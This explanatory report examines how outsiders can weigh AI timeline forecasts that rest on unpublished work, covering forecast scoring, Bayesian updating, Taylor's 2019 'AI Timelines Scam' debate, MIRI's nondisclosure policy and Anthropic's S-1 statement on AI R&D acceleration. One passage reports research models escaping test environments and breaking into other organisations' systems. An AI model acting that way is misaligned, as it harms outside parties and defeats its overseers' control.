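# Why predictions of AI progress from a small group's unpublished work are hard for outsiders to assess

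## What is a forecast based on unpublished work?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of how likely some event is by a given date, such as a machine winning a mathematics medal by 2025 or AI being able to run its own research by 2030. Forecasters can usually cite public evidence, such as test scores or the price of computing. But sometimes the main support is an idea, result or model that only a small group has seen, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust the group. Much of the leading research now happens inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish some of it late or not at all. Since about 2017, researchers and writers in the AI safety community, a loose network of people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, have argued over how to treat forecasts based on unpublished work.

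In this report, an insider is someone who has seen the evidence behind a forecast, and an outsider is someone who has not. An engineer at OpenAI is an outsider to a forecast based on an unpublished experiment at Anthropic, and perhaps to one based on another OpenAI team's unpublished experiment.

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability is called a timeline. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, but more precise definitions differ. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems as a percentage based on ten equally weighted abilities, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its later GPT-5 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead compare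 AI with skilled people, as Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*. Their "competent" AGI outperforms the typical skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and their "expert" AGI outperforms nine in ten skilled people. Two forecasters can therefore give dates years apart while disagreeing about little except the definition of AGI. Some of the researchers who developed the percentage score make this complaint in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published by AI Frontiers.

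### Scoring a forecast

Once the date has passed, anyone can mark a forecast that named a clear event. The usual method goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the squares for both outcomes, so its numbers come out twice as large.)

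In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. Among other things, they predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. By Brier's method, in which lower scores are better, the experts' forecast scores (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

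Brier wanted a scoring scheme that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed, and squaring the error achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain. Saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 50% to seem cautious gives 0.25, and saying 0% to seem decisive gives 0.30.

One bad score isn't enough to tell a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. That takes a series of questions, and some take years to resolve. The same tournament included a question on whether AGI will exist by 2030, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, and nobody can score either forecast yet.

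People can score a forecast from its number and the outcome without knowing the reasons behind it, so they can score a forecaster with secret evidence in the same way as anyone else. But they can do this only once the outcome is known, and they have to make most of their decisions before then.

### Four kinds of hidden evidence

What a forecaster is holding back can be any of these:

- **An unpublished idea.** Someone has a method or an argument and expects it to work. In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited the company's Olympiad result to a general approach "breaking new ground", in a post that Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, but the post was no recipe that a rival could follow.
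- **An unpublished experiment.** Someone has run a test and outsiders have at most the headline. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model, a figure that Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*
- **An unreleased model.** The system exists and works, but only insiders can use it. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, with a research version of Claude that the public cannot use, as the Axios reporter Mills (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*.
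- **A general impression.** Someone works near the research and has a feel for its speed. In September 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that by late 2026 or 2027 AI would outsmart Nobel laureates in many fields, a remark that AI Frontiers reports without any particular result behind it.

A forecast may rest on unpublished ideas, experiments, unreleased models or a general impression. These overlap in practice, since an impression is presumably made of half-remembered ideas, experiments and models, but each is uncertain in a different way. An idea may fail when somebody tries it. An experiment has at least been run, though its result may not repeat or may not hold at a larger scale. The doubt about an unreleased model is mostly about the range of problems it can handle. Mathematicians can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but nobody outside Anthropic can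 find out how often the same model fails on easier problems. Someone with a general impression couldn't publish it even if they wanted to, because there is no document to hand over.

### How results become public

Hidden work often comes out in the end, and how much a reader can then check depends on the route.

The quickest way to make a result public is a company announcement, such as a blog post, a press release, or a series of social media messages. Wei's post about the Olympiad is an example. He wrote that the model had worked on the 2025 problems under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. A reader can learn from such an announcement who claimed what, when, and under what stated conditions. If the company attaches the model's answers, a reader can check those too. But outsiders could not test this experimental model on any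 problems beyond the Olympiad's six.

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online without waiting for other specialists to approve it. It normally sets out the method and the numbers, so a reader can follow the reasoning and look for errors. To repeat the work, outsiders also need access to the models it studied. Hendrycks and colleagues scored models that the public could use, so a sceptic could put similar questions to the same models. If a preprint is about a model that only a company's staff can use, a sceptic outside the company can read the description but can't test it.

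In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to specialists, who may demand changes or reject it. This catches weak arguments and missing comparisons, but reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so they too take the raw results largely on trust. Some journals have further requirements. *Science*, for example, requires researchers to share the data and code underlying their research articles, a policy Phelan (2026) describes in *First Editorial of 2026*.

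When a group releases its code or model, readers can run it themselves. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers set by training, gives the most access, because anyone with enough computing power can then test and alter the model for as long as they like. Access through a website or a paid interface is more limited, because the company chooses the version and its safeguards and can withdraw it. Even after a full release, readers can test only the current model. A forecast is about the next one, so how far the test results support it is still open to argument.

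### Taking someone's word

Until the work is published, outsiders have to rely on testimony, which is someone's word used as evidence for something the listener can't check. Testimony can be good evidence. For example, it is how people know their own date of birth. Its worth depends on whether the speaker is honest, was in a position to know, and is competent to judge what they saw.

Testimony about AI often passes through several people before it reaches the reader. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released. Readers have to trust Mills's account of the sources and the sources' account of the models. Outsiders rely on testimony even when a company is frank. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had got out of their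 test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outside the labs there was "no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

How far should testimony move a listener? The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

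new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a shop is shut, and then a neighbour says that it is. The neighbour would say so 80% of the time if the shop were shut, and 10% of the time, mistakenly, if it were open. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80 ÷ 10 = 8. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 8 to 4, so the probability that the shop is shut rises from 20% to about 67%. If the neighbour always said the shop was shut, whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

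The same calculation can be applied to forecasters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, put it at 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out in advance how observers might adjust their trust in the two of them. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky's standing would double relative to Christiano's, because 16 ÷ 8 = 2. If it didn't, Christiano's would rise by a factor of about 1.1, from 92 ÷ 84. One commenter thought doubling was far too much and proposed a factor nearer 1.05. Christiano largely conceded the point, since neither man had studied the question very carefully. Nobody in the exchange disputed the multiplication, only the number to put into it. Choosing that number is most of the difficulty when outsiders can't see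 the evidence.

### Who plans around a timeline

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget partly because expectations about AI had changed. When officials negotiated the current budget, von der Leyen (2025) said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but they now expected it in 2026. In November 2025 more than 70 scientists asked her to retract the statement, RTÉ reported in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), wrote in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the number of signatories later passed 200. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, their letter traced the claim to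 remarks by the heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, who all have a financial stake in whether it is true.

In answer to a request for documents, the Commission also cited the academic Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and the scientific literature, as L'Indipendente noted in *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). A spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was preparing for different scenarios and was not predicting human-level AI in 2026. By the end of that year AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the date looks much more plausible now than it did to the signatories. That doesn't show whether the Commission had good grounds for it in May 2025, because a lucky guess could have turned out just as well.

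Funders and individuals face smaller versions of the same choice. In many cases, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C ÷ L. If preparing for AGI by 2030 would cost a foundation a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 5%. The foundation should prepare if it accepts the experts' estimate of 9%, but not if it accepts the superforecasters' 1%. A hint from a trusted insider could move its estimate across the threshold, and might do the same for a student deciding whether to begin a six-year doctorate.

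Such hints carry more weight now because companies use their strongest models before the public sees them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a system is running but only within the organisation that built it. Outsiders can learn about a public product from user reports, press coverage and independent tests, but they know only what the company decides to tell them about an internal one. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has said its staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. The first date has passed, and outsiders can judge whether OpenAI met that goal only from what OpenAI chooses to show.

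If internal models also speed up the research that produces their successors, the pace of progress depends on something outsiders can't observe. Public test scores are a poor substitute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these scores mostly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how well they translate into faster research in a real laboratory. They want companies to track more direct measures, such as how researchers spend their time, but accept that some of these may be too sensitive to share beyond auditors and key officials. For example, when the independent evaluator METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, the public got a redacted version.

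## What exactly can an outsider not check?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a blog post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. It described an unnamed AI organisation which said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, and that many of its reasons were secret because anyone who learned them could build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation. One reader guessed that the organisation was MIRI, which had announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default.

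An organisation might say exactly these things if it was honest and had dangerous evidence, if it was lying, or if it had fooled itself, so its statements alone do little to help outsiders judge whether to believe it. Taylor, who couldn't examine the secret reasons either, asked instead who gains when people believe that AGI is near.

Part of the answer was that the leader of a large project has to claim it is worth a lot of money, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is close. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, which Taylor said received €1.3 billion from the EU. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, but it did not.

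Fear of rivals can also bring in money. Taylor compared talk of an "AI gap" with the missile gap of the Cold War, when the US Air Force helped justify building more weapons by overstating the Soviet arsenal. (Taylor called the missile gap a lie, but a commenter replied that Taylor's linked source described failed intelligence and political manipulation, rather than quite a lie.) In the AI version, the claim is that someone else will soon build AGI carelessly, so careful people must build it first and discuss their plans in private. Taylor thought there was little evidence for such claims.

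Taylor also argued that the field punishes its critics. Other researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day could not produce general intelligence. Taylor saw something similar in the hostile Twitter replies to the psychologist Gary Marcus when he criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. The evidence for this claim was thinner. One of the people Taylor quoted, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, wrote in to say that the quotation was slightly out of context and that he was more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note linking to the correction.

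Incentives like these are a reason to distrust what a group says, but they aren't evidence about what it has found. Taylor partly conceded this, writing that the post would have been very different, or wouldn't exist, if the technical arguments for near-term AGI had seemed any good. The argument about motives therefore depended on a technical judgement, for which Taylor mostly relied on Marcus's published criticisms.

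### Five links between a secret and a date

A forecast from hidden evidence can fail even if the forecaster is honest. Suppose a laboratory announces that it has found a new training method, that the method will lead to AGI by 2030, and that it can't describe the method. An outsider can rely on the announcement only if the result exists, is correct, is representative rather than the best of many tries, and supports the date, and if the laboratory has reported it candidly.

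Of these, the result's existence is probably the easiest to accept, because a wholly invented result is hard to keep up in an organisation whose staff can leave and talk. But "we have a result" can mean a finished experiment, a promising first run or a plan that everyone there likes. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't open the code and logs as insiders can.

A result can exist and still be wrong. The program that marks the answers may have a bug, or the test questions may have been in the training data, so that the model is repeating answers from that data instead of solving the problems. Once a group publishes its method, people with no stake in it look for such mistakes. Until then, only colleagues look, and they tend to share the assumptions that led to the mistakes.

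Outsiders also can't check how many methods the group tried. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If researchers try 20 such methods, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who hears only about the one that passed will think it far more impressive than it is. Published papers often leave out failed attempts too, but when a group releases its model, readers can run and count their own tries.

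Predicting a date from the result requires a further argument. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the present pace and the new method doubles the speed of the work it affects. If it affects all of the work, AGI is five years away. If it affects only half, AGI is seven and a half years away, because that half takes two and a half years and the rest still takes five. An outsider doesn't know how much of the work the method affects or what other obstacles the laboratory has assumed away. The insiders may not know either. They have seen the result of their experiment but not how later work will go, so their advantage over a well-read outsider is likely to be smallest here.

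A report can mislead without containing a false statement. The writer can leave out a caveat, round a number up, or call a result "typical" after looking mainly at the good ones. People do this without noticing, especially if they want the result to be true. The usual way to check a report's candour is to compare it with the full work, which an outsider can't see.

### How the doubts multiply

Suppose an outsider is 80% confident in each of the five links. If the links are independent, so that one failing doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To be 80% confident in the whole chain, the outsider would need to be nearly 96% confident in each link. A single weak link can account for most of the doubt. If four links are at 95% and one is at 50%, the chance that all five hold is about 41%.

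In practice, the links aren't independent. A group that is careful about bugs is probably also careful about counting its failures, and an honest group is honest about both. If the same 80% of groups got every link right and the other 20% got every link wrong, the answer would be 80% instead of 33%. If no group ever failed at more than one link, the five 20% chances of failure would add up to 100%, and no group would get every link right. Good habits tend to go together, so the true figure for most groups should be between 33% and 80%.

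Sceptics can also misuse this method. A sceptic who splits the same claim into ten links and gives each an 80% chance will get 11% overall, and with enough links any claim can look very unlikely. Readers can guard against this by estimating how likely each link is to hold *given that the earlier ones did*. Someone who already accepts that a result exists and is correct may need little more persuading that the group described it fairly.

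The remaining 67% is the chance that the hidden evidence doesn't support the prediction. It is not the chance that AGI will come later than 2030, because the outsider would still have the public evidence, and that may also suggest 2030.

### Why scoring the forecast later helps so little

Brier's method works on forecasts with secret reasons too, but in practice the record is slow to arrive and hard to read.

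The prediction in Taylor's post has a deadline of 2039. It contains the word "probably" instead of a numerical probability and doesn't define AGI, so people may well still disagree in 2040 about whether it was correct. Taylor also cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a period that ends in 2029.

Even a clear success is weak evidence that a forecaster has real insight. If one in ten people who claim secret insight have it and are right 90% of the time, while the rest guess and are right 30% of the time, then out of 100 such people, about 9 will be right through insight and 27 through luck. The chance that someone who makes one correct forecast has insight is therefore 9 ÷ 36, or 25%. A second success raises it to 50% and a third to 75%. Weather forecasters can collect three successes in a week, but the arrival of AGI is a single event, so forecasting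 it can't produce a similar track record.

A failed forecast is even harder to learn from. If 2039 passes without AGI, the secret result may have been a mistake, or it may have been sound but stopped working at a larger scale. Or the forecast may have reasonably given AGI a 70% chance, and the less likely outcome happened. If the group's reasons were public, critics could find the faulty step and other people could stop relying on it. Otherwise, the group chooses the explanation, and even an honest one may identify the wrong step.

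A correct prediction also wouldn't show outsiders that the secret method works. AGI could arrive on time by an unrelated route. The forecaster would still get a good score, and outsiders couldn't tell that the method had played no part.

### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

Seven years after Taylor's post, Anthropic made a claim with some of the same features in an S-1. A company that plans to sell shares to the public files this document to describe its business and risks to US regulators and investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of one paragraph from the S-1. In the version filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On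 10 November it said that it had met the threshold.

The threshold concerns AI R&D acceleration, which is how much AI speeds up its own research and development. Anthropic's policy sets the line at a doubling, meaning two years' worth of progress in one. More staff or computing power may contribute, but it has to be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend has to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such a doubling. Anthropic relied on expectation, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said that the decision did not come from what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in its published safety report on the new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had written that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner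 notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

A company has good reason to let its expectations count in safety decisions. Test scores show how fast research was going when the company built the models being tested, so waiting for them makes those decisions late. But relying on expectations leaves outsiders with very little to examine.

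Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic has forecasts of some kind. METR, which saw internal data for its November assessment, listed "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the things it couldn't pass on because of Anthropic's redactions. The future models may be only partly trained or may not exist yet.

Whether the forecasts are any good is much less clear. Anthropic says it has missed an acceleration before. The speed-up is also hard to measure, even for people with the data. In August Anthropic put it at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of the same report, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If people with the data can disagree about the recent past, a forecast close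 to the threshold could easily fall on the wrong side of it.

An outsider can't tell how representative the forecasts are. Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how many measures of progress it looked at, or how many of them pointed to a doubling. The phrase "overall rate of progress" suggests that Anthropic considered several measures together rather than picking the one that showed the fastest progress, but the wording alone is weak evidence of that.

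The statement's main weakness is that it gives no date. It also doesn't give the amount of acceleration that the company expects, so nobody will ever be able to score it. If progress hasn't doubled by 2028, Anthropic will still have told the truth, provided that in November 2026 it did expect a doubling.

Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, which gives a company a strong reason not to claim a belief it doesn't hold, but this is less of a safeguard against sincere forecasts that turn out wrong. The commercial incentives for candour are mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October version as making "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, the core of the company's business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who accepts that plan would welcome news that the loop is closing. But meeting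 the threshold also calls for the tighter security and closer monitoring the company has planned, and it invites questions from regulators, so Anthropic also had reasons to delay announcing it. Even a true statement can fall short of candour. The August figure of 1.97 was below 2, but few readers would have guessed from the published wording how close it was, and METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

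Anthropic was more open here than it had to be, since it let METR in. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the AI companies. Still, a reader of the S-1 who wants to know whether the company's research is about to double in speed is in roughly the same position as Taylor's readers in 2019. Both have a conclusion from a source that sounds sincere, but no way to follow the reasoning.

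### What Taylor's critics said

Many of the replies to Taylor were about the word "scam". Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, didn't want to use "lie" or "scam" for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning, and later wrote a separate post against stretching such words. Taylor answered that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme regardless of how aware of it he was. The choice of word matters less to someone who only wants to know how far to trust a forecast, because a biased report and a dishonest one can be equally wrong. It matters a good deal for what to do next, because an honestly biased researcher will probably welcome a second opinion but is unlikely to do so after being called a fraud.

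Alexander's other objection was more damaging. He thought that Taylor could have written an equally convincing post about pressures towards *long* timelines, which would give the actual post a likelihood ratio of 1. Taylor replied that an equally convincing post would have required lying, but other commenters easily found material for one. AI research had been through "winters", when funding collapsed after broken promises, and researchers who remembered them were afraid of looking credulous. One commenter listed famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had publicly said that AGI was a long way off. Another pointed out that the most comfortable thing for a researcher to say is that AGI is remote but ordinary applications of AI will be enormous, because this attracts money and avoids awkward questions about safety.

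Nobody in the thread measured these pressures, so it's hard to say which was stronger. But if one pushes predictions earlier and the other pushes them later, an outsider who knows only that the insiders have incentives can't tell which way to adjust the predicted date.

Sarah Constantin, a writer and researcher who took part in the original discussion, revisited it six years later. In 2019 Constantin had counted herself among the people who thought deep learning was useful for certain applications, and had expected a crash in public opinion that would also reduce funding for legitimate research. She later wrote that she had been "way too bearish" about AI's everyday economic and practical impact. The boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. This is a clear example of why motives are a poor guide to truth, but it doesn't show that the secret reasons in Taylor's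 story were sound. A forecast of AGI within 20 years looks much less bold in 2026 than it did in 2019, but mostly because of public developments, and many of the people who were right about the direction had no secrets.

Other commenters defended the person with the secret. One imagined a researcher, Alice, who has good reasons to think a topic is dangerous to discuss, but anyone who heard those reasons would learn the dangerous thing. Alice can't share the information or explain why she can't. If outsiders treat her silence as a sign of bad faith, they punish her for knowing something and for being careful with it. Another commenter gave the example of someone who expects AGI soon because two existing technologies would fit together neatly. If they said so, everyone would know which two to try.

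Taylor thought Alice could still defend her claim by arguing from historical or hypothetical cases, or by telling the secret to someone both she and the doubters trust. If she refused to do any of this, Taylor thought it fair that her reputation should suffer, because she was unlikely to be right. The first option is risky because even a vague explanation can give something away. One commenter described how Soviet planners noticed that the official case for the American Space Shuttle made no economic sense, concluded that it must have a secret purpose, and built a copy to be ready. There was apparently no such purpose, but the commenter thought that if there had been, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A trusted go-between is better, but the public then has to rely on the go-between's word instead of Alice's.

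One commenter made the most practical suggestion in the discussion, which would require much less of Alice. She could publish her probabilities for each date and estimate roughly what percentage of her reasoning comes from technical views she won't share, and what percentage from base rates and other arguments she will. The commenter added that openness is less harmful than it looks, because predictions about how AI will develop are usually wrong. A leaked reason would therefore usually be wrong too, and a rival who acted on it would mostly be wasting time.

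A percentage of one's reasoning is hard to interpret, and two probabilities would be clearer. Suppose Alice says that from public evidence alone she would put AGI by 2030 at 10%, and that her secret raises this to 40%. Her odds have gone from 1 to 9 to 2 to 3, so she is treating the secret as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. An outsider still can't check any of the five links, but they can see how much the secret changes her forecast, ask whether an untested result justifies a likelihood ratio of 6, and score both probabilities when 2030 comes.

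Anthropic could have done something similar on 10 November without describing any model. It could have given the speed-up it expected, a date, and its probability with and without the forecasts it was keeping private. The company said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason to withhold a method but a much weaker reason to withhold a probability.

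## Why do groups withhold their evidence, and what does silence reveal?

A company might keep a new training method private because the method is dangerous, rivals would copy it, another group could finish the work first and take the credit, the experiments aren't complete, or the method doesn't work. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies from the lack of a paper alone.

In the safety community, an information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread. A method for building a much more capable AI would be an information hazard if the people likely to use it couldn't control the result. Similarly, Mills reports that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that finished but unreleased models are too unsafe to release.

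Commercial advantage is probably a more common motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

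Researchers who want credit for making a discovery first have a reason to publish quickly, but publishing half a result shows competitors where to look, and one of them may finish it. Similarly, an inventor has to publish a method to patent it, but Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) notes that a developer may hide the work until it is far enough along to qualify. Groups that keep work secret for these reasons usually disclose it once it is finished. Much other unpublished work is just unfinished. Writing a clear paper can take months, and a careful group may want to repeat an experiment before telling anyone.

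Some groups stay silent because they have nothing to show. In 2014, investors valued the blood-testing company Theranos at $10 billion based on its false claim that its machine could test for hundreds of diseases using a few drops of blood. Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry* (2022) compares Theranos with secretive AI researchers. It reports that the company's story was discredited soon after the scientist John Ioannidis criticised the company in a medical journal in February 2015.

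Theranos's silence was weak evidence of fraud. Healthcare Dive describes research which found that other highly valued health start-ups also published little, and that less well-funded ones may have published even less. Suppose 90% of fraudulent start-ups publish little, and so do 60% of honest ones. A fraudulent start-up is then 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to publish little (90 ÷ 60). If one start-up in 20 is fraudulent, learning that a particular one publishes little raises the chance of fraud from 5% to only about 7%.

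A group can have several motives for withholding evidence, and it chooses which one to announce. The most flattering reason it can give is that publication would be dangerous, which implies that the work is powerful and the group is responsible, but a group whose experiment failed could give the same reason.

What a group publishes offers some clue to why it withholds the rest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that they reveal more about what their models can do than about the risks. Good test scores help sell a product, while admitting a risk can invite lawsuits. This suggests that commercial interests strongly influence what the public sees, though in a particular case the real motive may still be that the evidence is dangerous to publish.

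### MIRI's policy of 2018

MIRI gave an unusually full account of its reasons for withholding research. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

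The policy covered research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One of MIRI's aims was to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be easier to understand and steer. Gradient descent is the process of repeated small corrections by which most modern AI systems learn. MIRI wasn't trying to build a more powerful AI, and Soares wrote that the new methods wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon. He guessed that most outsiders would consider the work of only academic interest.

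Soares worried about an indirect danger, which he explained with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster, so if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to developing systems that can. Discoveries like that might help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares couldn't tell in advance which example MIRI's discoveries would resemble and thought it could take years to find out, so he favoured delaying publication.

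Most of Soares's other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought its researchers would work faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to strangers. He compared their ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to express the ideas in a few equations. Researchers had also noticed themselves avoiding whole lines of thought in case they led somewhere dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

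Soares expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and get useful criticism, and donors would struggle to judge whether its work deserved their money.

Many people at MIRI thought AGI could plausibly come soon, but Soares reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines" among the staff, and the announcement was not a forecast of when it would arrive. He also pointed out that the danger of publishing would matter less if AGI was close, because other researchers would have little time to turn MIRI's theories into working systems. The precaution therefore made more sense if AGI was further off, and outsiders would have been wrong to take it as a hint that MIRI knew AGI was near. MIRI's urgency came partly from a fear of early AGI, but Soares attributed that fear to the speed of recent progress in machine learning, much of which outsiders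 could see for themselves.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction Axios had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research. It attributed the policy to MIRI's fear of helping to create an uncontrolled superintelligent machine, and left out MIRI's reasons about speed and concentration. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

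MIRI still published some work the following year, so "radio silent" was an exaggeration. But its review of 2018 shows how much harder the secrecy made it to judge the research. The MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had predicted, on a numerical scale, how much progress the organisation would make that year in five areas. By his own later scores, the published results fell short in three areas and matched his predictions in the other two. However, MIRI had kept more of its work private than he expected, and it warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. Readers couldn't tell whether the shortfalls reflected disappointing research or good research that MIRI had kept private. MIRI made no new public predictions for 2019 because it didn't know what it would choose to release.

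### How AI companies became less open

Secrecy was less common at the leading companies when Bostrom wrote about it in 2017. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. This openness served the companies' interests, because talented young researchers wanted to build their reputations and would have been harder to hire if they couldn't publish.

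Bostrom worried that openness would leave competitors close together near the end of a race to build superintelligent AI, because they would all have the same algorithms. Suppose the leading team needs six more months to make its system safe. With a two-year lead it can wait, but with a two-month lead it will fall behind a less careful rival if it does. This is an argument for secrecy about methods, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping to find flaws in the system. Bostrom thought developers probably fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get clearer feedback when a system fails to do something useful.

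Bostrom also distinguished between openness about code and scientific ideas, about safety methods, about goals, and about capabilities and expectations of future progress. He thought that sharing safety methods was good and that sharing goals was generally welcome. He was less sure about capabilities and expectations. Sharing them would help governments and other outsiders prepare, even without the technical details, but might also intensify the race.

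Bostrom noted that a project could begin in the open and close later, and the industry has broadly moved in that direction. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the aim was to protect the company's lead. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says some papers now faced a six-month embargo and researchers needed several approvals. Both articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. But by June 2026 The Information described reduced publication as a general trend among the companies with the most advanced models.

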